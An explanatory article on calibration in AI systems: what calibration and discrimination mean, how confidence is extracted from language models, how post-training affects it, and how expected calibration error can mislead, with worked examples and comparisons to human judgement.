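# Calibration in AI systems: measuring whether a model knows what it does not know, and how it compares with people

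## What calibration is and what it leaves out

Calibration is the agreement between the confidence an answerer states and the share of its answers that prove correct at that confidence. The answerer can be a person, a weather service or a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Someone who gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence and gets eighty of them right is calibrated at 80%. If the same holds at every level of confidence they use, they are calibrated without qualification. Forecasters use the word in the same way about events. For Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent chance happen in the long run. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the condition in symbols. Write Ŷ for the answer, Y for the truth and P̂ for the confidence.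 Perfect calibration then means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A single answer cannot show whether a person or model is well calibrated. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the psychological research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) point out that a statement assigned a probability of 0.7 can turn out false without the probability being wrong. But if a judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the judge's probabilities. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, and it can change when the set does.

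Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, and a negative result means underconfidence. Someone who averages 85% confidence and gets 70% right is overconfident by 15 points. Because this is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, an answerer might say 90% on half the questions and get 80% of those right, then say 50% on the other half and get 60% right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so overconfidence is zero, even though the answerer is miscalibrated at both levels. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a similar pattern in 4,138 rain forecasts, where the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high. An overall average would partly hide both errors. Expected calibration error, the usual summary figure for models, avoids this by averaging the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, regardless of direction.

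### The reliability diagram

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which psychologists call a calibration curve. To draw one, researchers collect many answers to questions whose correct answers are known, with a confidence for each. In a typical quiz item from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, people choose whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, then give the probability that their choice is correct. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, such as 60% to 69%, and plot the share correct in each group on the vertical axis against the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis.

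A calibrated answerer's points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean confidence was too high, and points above it mean confidence was too low. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, adds that the flatter the curve, the less you can infer about a change in the outcome from a change in the forecast. Guo and colleagues warn that the plain diagram does not show how many answers are in each group. A point far from the diagonal may rest on five answers or five thousand, so many versions include a histogram of the group sizes.

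### Two answerers, equally accurate

Suppose A and B answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. The questions come with no list of options, so confidence below 50% makes sense.

| Answerer | Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

A's reliability diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. B's has two points, one on the diagonal at 40% and one slightly below it, where confidence is 95% and accuracy is 90%. B averages 73% confidence and 70% accuracy, which makes it overconfident by 3 points, so A is the better model when judged only on calibration.

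Suppose you have time to check 40 of the answers. A gives you no reason to pick one over another, so you check 40 at random and catch about 12 of the 30 errors. With B, you check the 40 answers marked 40% and catch 24 errors, which leaves 6 among the other 60.

Unlike A, B shows discrimination, which is how well confidence separates an answerer's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists also call it resolution or relative accuracy. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, illustrate the problem with A by describing a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. They call this forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly observes that a language model has no calibration error if it always states its own overall accuracy,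 even though its right and wrong answers then get the same confidence.

DeGroot and Fienberg call what calibration leaves out refinement. Reading B's 95% as 90% makes B calibrated too. Anyone with B's corrected figures can then reproduce A's by ignoring them and writing 70% on everything, but nobody can derive B's figures from A's, so B is the more refined of the two. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, adds that a person who can consult only one of two calibrated experts should prefer the more refined one, whatever the decision. Poor calibration is a less serious fault than poor discrimination, because relabelling the figures can often correct it, given enough past answers to learn the right labels from, whereas no relabelling can give A any discrimination.

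An answerer can also discriminate perfectly between its right and wrong answers and still be poorly calibrated. If it says 99% on each of its 70 right answers and 90% on each of its 30 wrong ones, its confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but it is overconfident by 26 points. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses small examples of both cases to show that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other, and criticizes much earlier work in its area for measuring only discrimination.

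Measurements on real models support this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of reading a model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about four percentage points for each, too similar to rank them. But one, a consensus measure drawn from the model's behaviour, had more than twice the resolution of the model's stated confidence. This comparison is rough because the pooled figures use a different set of questions for each signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence was poorly calibrated and also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a random right answer carried more confidence than a random wrong one was only 0.53 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

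Good overall calibration can hide bad calibration in part of the set. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision-making models, found that one multilingual model had an average calibration gap of 4.5 points across all its Portuguese answers, but 31 points in the category for dates and times. Small groups inflate such gaps somewhat, but hardly by that much. High confidence also doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is correct. In the same audit, a system called Jev made 6 errors among 819 Portuguese answers at 97% confidence or more. That is an excellent record, but the confidence range doesn't show which six answers are wrong.

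A confidence estimator can score well on both calibration and discrimination without assessing the answers themselves. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each, and an estimator that used the difficulty of each question but not the content of the answers. The estimator was perfectly calibrated. It also ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one with probability 0.83, but only because easy questions have more right answers. It would assign the same confidence to two conflicting answers to the same question.

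Calibration is also separate from sincerity. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between how decisive a model sounds and how confident it is internally. A model can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong far more often than its confidence implies.

### What nobody can know and what one happens not to know

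Two people can both say 50% for different reasons. One may be predicting whether a fair coin will land heads. Nobody can do better than 50% on that, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, notes that no extra context or training data would help a language model do so. This uncertainty is aleatoric, which means that it comes from chance in the event itself. The other person may be unsure whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, but could find the answer in an atlas. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means that it comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced by learning more.

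Calibration does not distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Someone who says 50% on a thousand coin tosses and on a thousand two-choice questions about capital cities, and gets half of each right, is perfectly calibrated on both. The difference lies in discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Nobody can do this with a fair coin, so 50% is the best anyone can offer, but someone who knew some of the capitals could do it with the cities. Most forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty. Whether it rains tomorrow is partly chance, as far as any forecaster can tell, but better instruments would remove some of the uncertainty.

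The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even less clear for language models, because questions can be ambiguous. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model may know the answer and still vary its responses because the question has several readings. Researchers usually classify that variation as aleatoric, but a chatbot can reduce this supposedly irreducible uncertainty by asking the user which reading they meant. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI agents, argues that a single number for each kind of uncertainty fails to capture this sort of exchange. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that well-made question sets contain little ambiguity and treats what remains as negligible. That is reasonable for trivia with one accepted answer, but less so for the questions people bring to a chatbot.

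### Where the idea came from

Weather forecasters were the first to measure calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 predictions and counted how many came true. According to figures reproduced by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 98.5% of those he rated almost certain were correct, as were 93.8% of those he gave normal probability and 78.7% of those he marked doubtful. Historians long treated Cooke's work as the start of probability forecasting, although Murphy's *The early history of probability forecasts* (1998) reports that some of the reasoning is older. Cooke's weights were not percentages, and Wilks's *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (2014) suggests that the first recognisably modern probability forecasts may be Hallenbeck's, from 1920. *Calibrate* (2022)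 observes that the reliability diagram is essentially Hallenbeck's table redrawn as a line. In 1965 the US Weather Bureau began issuing rain probabilities nationwide, which produced more data than any laboratory could. In the Bureau's 1967–68 figures, one curve for the nearest forecast period used more than 16,800 forecasts and missed the diagonal by an average of 3 points.

Psychologists treated the question as one about self-knowledge. In a 1957 experiment, Joe Adams flashed words at ten people under gradually brighter light. Each person wrote down the word they thought they had seen and a confidence figure, which Adams had trained them to treat as the percentage of answers at that confidence level they expected to get right. They were badly underconfident, perhaps because they knew the same word would be shown again. In most later laboratory tasks, people were overconfident, and this became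 the field's main finding.

Machine learning researchers came to the problem through image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer neural network designed in 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 on the same 100 categories of picture. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues' explanation was that a large network keeps learning after it has classified nearly every training picture correctly, and can then improve its training score only by becoming more confident. Accurate neural networks are not always overconfident, however, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which newer image models were both accurate and well calibrated.

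### Acting on the figure

Users can act on calibrated probabilities without adjusting them first. Wilks stresses that this lets the forecaster supply the probability while the user decides what is at stake. In the simplest decision model in meteorology, you can pay a fixed cost to protect against a possible loss, and paying is worthwhile when the probability of the loss times its size exceeds the cost.

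If checking an answer costs $5 and catches any error, while a missed error costs $40, A's user sees a 30% risk on every answer, an expected loss of $12, and so checks all 100 for $500. B's user checks only the 40 doubtful answers, for $200, and loses $240 on the six errors among the other 60. The total is $440, so B's discrimination saves $60. If a missed error costs $80 instead, B's stated 95% confidence implies an expected loss of $4 per answer, and B's user still skips those 60. But their true error rate is 10%, so the true expected loss is $8 per answer and the total cost is $680. A's user still pays $500, so the loss from B's five points of overconfidence is now greater than the savings from its discrimination.

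Lichtenstein and colleagues cite work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards showing that in most real decisions, fairly large errors in the inputs make little difference to the expected result. They see two exceptions. The first is a decision that changes at a threshold near the stated probability. In their example, a doctor chooses between two treatments, one of which is better only if the patient has at least a 0.4 chance of a certain condition. A doctor who says 0.45 when 0.35 would have been calibrated picks the wrong treatment. The second exception is a decision with very high stakes, as in the safety analysis of nuclear reactors, where overconfident estimates at several stages compound instead of cancelling.

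Automated systems often compare a model's confidence with a threshold to decide what to do next. Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnostic program that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. With language models, software can use confidence to decide whether to look something up, send a question to another model or use more computation. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that for these purposes it matters when confidence is measured. On mathematics problems, the confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance before it attempted a solution, but separated them well afterwards.

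## How a confidence figure is obtained from a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. Researchers can take a confidence figure from those probabilities, from the text the model writes, or from its activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it runs.

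| Method | Access needed | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's probabilities | How likely this exact wording was |
| Stated confidence | Text only | The number the model writes when asked |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, many runs | How often the model gives the same answer |
| P(True) | Probabilities, or many runs | How likely the model is to call its answer true |
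| Probe | Activations, plus questions with known answers | How often the model was right when its activations looked similar |

These can differ widely on a single answer. Suppose you ask a model for the capital of Australia, and it would write "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 20%, "The capital is Canberra" 10%, "Sydney" 20% and "It's Sydney" 10%. (These figures, like the others for this question, are invented.)

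### Token probabilities

The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This gives 40% for "Canberra", although the model names the city 70% of the time when all wordings are counted. The method therefore counts 30 points of uncertainty about phrasing as uncertainty about the city. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

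They solved this by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so that each answer is a single token and wording no longer matters. In that format, the largest model they tested was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But when they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, because the model chose that option too rarely. It could compare concrete options, which is easier than judging whether any one of them is correct.

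Token probabilities also work best when the model chooses among lettered options. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 US medical licensing questions in 2024. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 for the probability of the chosen letter, and from 0.51 to 0.70 for the confidence the models stated. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which did not provide token probabilities at the time.

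The method fails for a different reason when a model writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the reasoning ends with "Parliament sits in Canberra, so the answer is". The next token will be "Canberra" with a probability near 100%, since anything else would contradict what the model has just written. Had the reasoning settled on Sydney, "Sydney" would get nearly 100% instead. Write q for the question, r for the reasoning and a for the answer. The probability that the model gives answer a is then

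$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r).$$

The final token's probability is only the last factor, and it is conditional on the one piece of reasoning the model happened to write. The model's uncertainty is in p(r | q), which is how often its reasoning leads to each city. Suppose 70% of its attempts lead to Canberra and 30% to Sydney, and the final token matches the reasoning 99% of the time. The model then answers "Canberra" with probability 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 70%, but in any single attempt the final token probability is 99% for whichever city the reasoning reached.

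*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that an answer's token probability can be very poorly calibrated. When three small models solved mathematics problems step by step, its expected calibration error was 68 to 75 points. Errors of that size would result if the models assigned probabilities near 100% to answers that were mostly wrong.

### Stated confidence

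You can also ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any chatbot, but the stated figure may not match how often the model gives that answer. A model that names Canberra 70% of the time may still reply "Canberra, 90%". The wording of the request also makes a large difference. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared several versions on models of the time. These asked for the figure with the answer or in a second turn, for one guess or several, and for numbers or phrases such as "almost certain", which were converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each helped most consistently. On science exam questions, it cut ChatGPT's calibration error from 23 points with one guess to 6.5 with four. Asking the model to reason first did not help.

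The main weakness of stated confidence is that models use little of the scale. In Bentegeac and colleagues' tests, every model's median figure was between 90 and 100. The figures were usually multiples of five, and they stayed high when the answers were wrong.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how a stated confidence figure forms in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They replaced the activations at the line break after an answer with those from another question, on which the model had stated low confidence. Its stated confidence fell, though the question and answer were unchanged. An assessment was therefore already present just after the answer, before the model had processed any request for one, so the figure was not just made up on request. The activations at that point explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for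 token probabilities. Most of the experiments gave similar results on a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

Stated confidence draws on more than the token probabilities. However, Gemma's stated confidence was a worse guide to correctness than the average token probability of its answers, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Researchers can instead ask the same question ten times, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. If seven of the ten answers are "Canberra", the confidence figure for that answer is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, but it still works when the model reasons before answering, because each run has its own reasoning and the count directly estimates p(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question.

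With free-form answers, someone has to decide which ones count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a second language model or a similar tool. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

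$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c),$$

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. For Australia, the five wordings treated separately give 2.12 bits. Grouping them into Canberra (70%) and Sydney (30%) gives 0.88, and if every answer meant the same thing the entropy would be zero. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, entropy by meaning reached an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy by wording.

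Grouping a model's answers can go wrong. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

A more serious limit is that agreement only reveals errors that vary from run to run. If a model has learned that Australia's capital is Sydney and says so ten times out of ten, agreement gives it 100% confidence. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant for errors like this. The limit is easy to overlook in results such as the almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 that Cacioli (2026) reports in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, using ten samples from a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Cacioli's confidence figure counts how many of the ten samples were correct, so computing it requires the answer key, and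 a user who had the key would not need a confidence figure.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also had the model check its own answers. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "(A)" is the confidence figure, which they call P(True). The answer's wording matters much less here, because the method scores a one-token verdict instead of the answer itself. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding worked examples improved P(True), as did adding several of the model's other attempts when the questions had short answers.

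A model will often accept whatever answer you show it. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) give the example that a model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might assign 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and also 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They generated ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, check each one separately. The probabilities for conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%, and the average total was higher on questions the model had got wrong. So many answers were rated at or near 100% that even a very strict cut-off would have let through about a quarter of the wrong ones.

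They correct this by dividing each candidate's figure by the total. If the model gives 80% to Canberra and 60% to Sydney, Canberra's corrected figure is 80/140, or 57%. They then average the corrected figure with the agreement among samples, because a model can favour different candidates when it writes an answer and when it checks one. In their test of 1,000 questions, the answer Qwen was most likely to write was also the one it rated most likely to be true only 592 times.

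### A probe

A probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be correct. Researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record the activations at a fixed point such as the end of the question, and fit the formula's weights to predict which questions the model gets right. For the Australia question, the probe might give a 65% chance of a correct answer before the model starts writing.

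Probes often discriminate well. On trivia questions, Cacioli found an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence and 0.81 for a probe of its last layer. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, and its performance depends on the questions used to fit it. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor to estimate whether a model could answer a given question, adjusting the whole model as well as adding a formula on top. After training on trivia alone, the predictor's AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Adding that task and others to the training raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.85.

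### What post-training does to confidence

Companies build a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training teaches a base model to predict text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The base model tends to be well calibrated, at least in its token probabilities, because pre-training rewards it for matching how often each token comes next. Post-training does not require the probabilities to match those frequencies.

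OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known illustration, a pair of reliability diagrams for the probabilities of the letters A to D on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's curve is close to the diagonal, and post-training moves it well away. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect a year earlier. Their post-trained models put too much probability on the favoured option, so the researchers flattened the probabilities by setting the temperature to 2.5, which turns 99% against 1% into about 86% against 14%. This largely restored calibration on three tests.

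Tian and colleagues then found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was often better calibrated than their probabilities. On trivia, GPT-4's calibration error was 2.4 points for stated confidence and 7.8 for probabilities. Token probabilities did better in the later medical results, but the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues could not see the models' token probabilities, so they estimated them from agreement among ten samples of free-form answers. They therefore compared stated confidence with agreement, and their main result concerns calibration, not discrimination. On discrimination, stated confidence did worse than agreement on all three question sets for Claude 1 and on two of the three for Llama 2.

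Post-training can also raise stated confidence. Miao and Ungar report averages for three small open models from 2023 and 2024, before and after instruction training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 19% and 52% before, depending on the test, and 88% after. Qwen2.5 7B went from between 59% and 67% to 88%. Mistral 7B showed no clear rise, averaging between 34% and 65% before and 63% after. These comparisons are rough because Miao and Ungar don't say which questions the post-trained averages come from, and they give two very different averages on the same question set for each of the base Llama and Mistral models.

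Reasoning models get a further round of reinforcement learning, usually with one reward for a right answer and none for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) points out that this makes guessing free, and that it often degrades calibration as a side effect. Its remedy, called RLCR, has the model state a confidence c and changes the reward to

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated at 90% now earns −0.81, while a wrong answer at 10% earns −0.01. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) does something similar with a logarithmic penalty.

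Such rewards work less well when a model rarely gives low confidence figures. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested three small open reasoning models and found that they gave a confidence below 50% on fewer than 5% of their answers, and that high confidence was common even on wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model outputs, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30% gets almost no feedback on doing so. RLCR training lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Fine-tuning the model before RLCR on examples that covered the whole range of confidence improved both calibration error and AUROC.

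### What models hold and what they state

If a probe predicts a model's errors better than the model's stated confidence does, the model seems to contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Miao and Ungar make the most detailed case for this. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

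Miao and Ungar then showed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. They found the direction by prompting each model to sound more or less sure about the same questions and averaging the difference in activations. Adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference, a technique called steering, changed Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. Finally, they used a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem and steered its stated confidence to match.

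| Model | Calibration error before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' poor calibration is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". The steering results alone don't establish that. The probe was trained on problems with known answers, and using those answers to adjust the unsteered models' stated figures might also have cut the calibration error. The 0.80 correlation is better evidence, because it concerns which questions the model gets right. But a probe may partly detect that a question is hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked for this by training predictors for two models of similar ability, and found that each predicted its own model's successes only somewhat better than the other model's.

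The right angle between the two directions is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar also derived the directions by a different method. With that method, the similarity between them rose as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but that prompt asks for the confidence figure first. These results all come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

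Faithful calibration means that a model's expressed confidence matches its internal confidence. It is separate from what researchers call factual calibration, which means that expressed confidence matches how often the model's answers are correct. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample and states 99% confidence is faithful but wrong. A model that states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% right is factually calibrated, but it is not faithful if its samples agree on some questions and vary on others.

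Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to be faithful, meaning that the confidence a model states matches how consistently it makes the same claim across samples. The model attaches a confidence to each sentence it writes and also predicts how well its confidence and consistency will match. Answers with an above-average match get extra reward, and more of it if the prediction was accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect faithfulness, this training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Much larger models scored lower even with a prompt designed to help them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61.

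Those scores show that leading models from 2025 and 2026 still don't reliably express the uncertainty visible in their own samples, but not how often the models are wrong when they sound sure. "Internal confidence" here means agreement among samples, so it also misses errors that a model repeats every time. Faithfulness can improve while factual calibration gets worse. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the new method made Llama more faithful (0.84 against 0.77), but its internal confidence matched its accuracy less well, with an average squared error of 0.26 against 0.20.

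### Which methods allow a comparison with people

People can state their confidence or choose whether to answer. A fair comparison has to use one of these methods for both people and models, even if a probe would make the model look better. Other methods can't be used on people, who have no token probabilities and would remember their earlier answers if asked the same question ten times. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), a review, finds that people and models can sometimes appear quite similar in how well they judge their own knowledge. That similarity is hard to interpret if the figures for people and models came from different methods.

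The model and the people it is compared with need matching instructions too. Tian and colleagues ask for several guesses because psychologists found that considering alternatives reduces people's overconfidence, so a study that asks the model for four guesses should also ask people for four. Both should give their confidence figure at the same point, before or after answering, and on the same scale. Each should also answer only once, because no person could supply the 50 replies that Miao and Ungar average to get each steered figure. If the study instead measures confidence by whether they choose to answer, both need the same penalty for a wrong answer, because with no penalty it makes sense to answer everything, however unsure you are.

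## Measuring calibration error and where the measure misleads

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. It uses the same groups of answers, which researchers call bins. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring its direction. Then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

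$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins and |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m.

All of answerer A's answers fall in one bin, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so A's ECE is 0. Answerer B has a gap of 5 points on its 60 answers at 95% and no gap on its 40 answers at 40%:

$$\text{ECE}_B = \tfrac{60}{100}\,|0.90 - 0.95| + \tfrac{40}{100}\,|0.40 - 0.40| = 0.03.$$

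Lower is better, so A beats B, although only B's confidence helps you find the errors.

### Flat confidence

A gets its perfect score by stating its overall accuracy on every question. On an easy test, even a rough estimate of its accuracy can give an answerer a low ECE. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that gets 96% right and always says 99% has an ECE of 3 points, the same as B's, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

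In a small benchmark about birds, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the best ECE of six OpenAI and Anthropic models. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026), a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), describes asking the models how many members various genera, families and orders of birds have. The models gave low, middle and high estimates, meant as 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. DanRKAlex calls GPT-4o's first place a misranking, because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the smallest errors in their estimates. A companion post, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, reports that Sonnet 5 was far better calibrated than the other models on birds whose classification is undisputed.

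The benchmark had only 54 questions per model, and DanRKAlex estimates that distinguishing Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000. Much of the ranking may therefore be noise, but GPT-4o got its good score the same way A did.

### The choice of bins

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, uses ten. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also uses ten, but puts the same number of answers in each bin instead of making the bins equally wide.

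The choice of bins can change the result completely. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, shown here with round numbers. A model assigns 49% confidence to half of its answers, all of which are wrong, and 51% to the other half, all of which are right. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 50%, so the two halves fall in separate bins. Each bin has a 49-point gap between confidence and accuracy, which makes the ECE 49 points. With 15 equal bins, both halves fall in the middle bin, which runs from 46.7% to 53.3%. Average confidence and accuracy there are both 50%, so the ECE is zero.

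Real data are rarely this extreme, though Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), however, got nearly identical results in *How Flawed Is ECE?* when they compared ordinary ECE with a smoothed version on standard image classifiers. They also proved that, with a finite set of cases, a tiny change in confidence can make ECE jump only if the model gives several cases exactly the same probability. Image classifiers seldom do this because their probabilities run to many decimal places, but a language model that states 90% or 95% on most of its answers does it constantly. Their result is therefore less reassuring for stated confidence than for token probabilities.

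Round confidence values also tend to fall exactly on bin boundaries, so the ECE can depend on which bin they are put in. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on half of its answers and gets 96% of them right, then gives 100% confidence on the other half and gets 94% right. If the 90% answers go in the lower bin, the two halves are in separate bins and the ECE is 6 points. If they go in the upper bin, both halves share a bin where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the opposite errors cancel and the ECE is zero.

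Narrower bins leave less room for errors to cancel. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that even 15 bins understated the error for some models. But narrower bins also hold fewer answers, which causes a different problem.

### Error from chance alone

Suppose a bin holds 20 answers at 70% confidence, and the model's true accuracy on such questions is also 70%. You would expect 14 right answers, but the actual number will often be 12 or 13, or 15 or 16. On average it misses by 1.6 answers, which is 8 percentage points. For n answers with true accuracy p, the average miss is roughly

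$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}},$$

so halving it takes four times as many questions. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance misses in different bins add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated answerer with 20 answers in each of ten bins, spread over the whole scale, would get an ECE of about 7 points on average.

The same arithmetic weakens the comparison between A and B. Even if B's stated confidence levels were exactly right, its ECE on 100 questions would average almost 4 points by chance. B's ECE of 3 points is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, and A's ECE of zero was partly luck.

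Roelofs and colleagues tested this by simulating a million sets of 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model. ECE with 15 bins was consistently well above zero. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a miscalibration of 2 points reliably, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10 points. They averaged squared gaps, so these figures are only a rough guide to ordinary ECE. Many current benchmarks are small by this standard. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a calibration benchmark with 300 questions from a prediction market.

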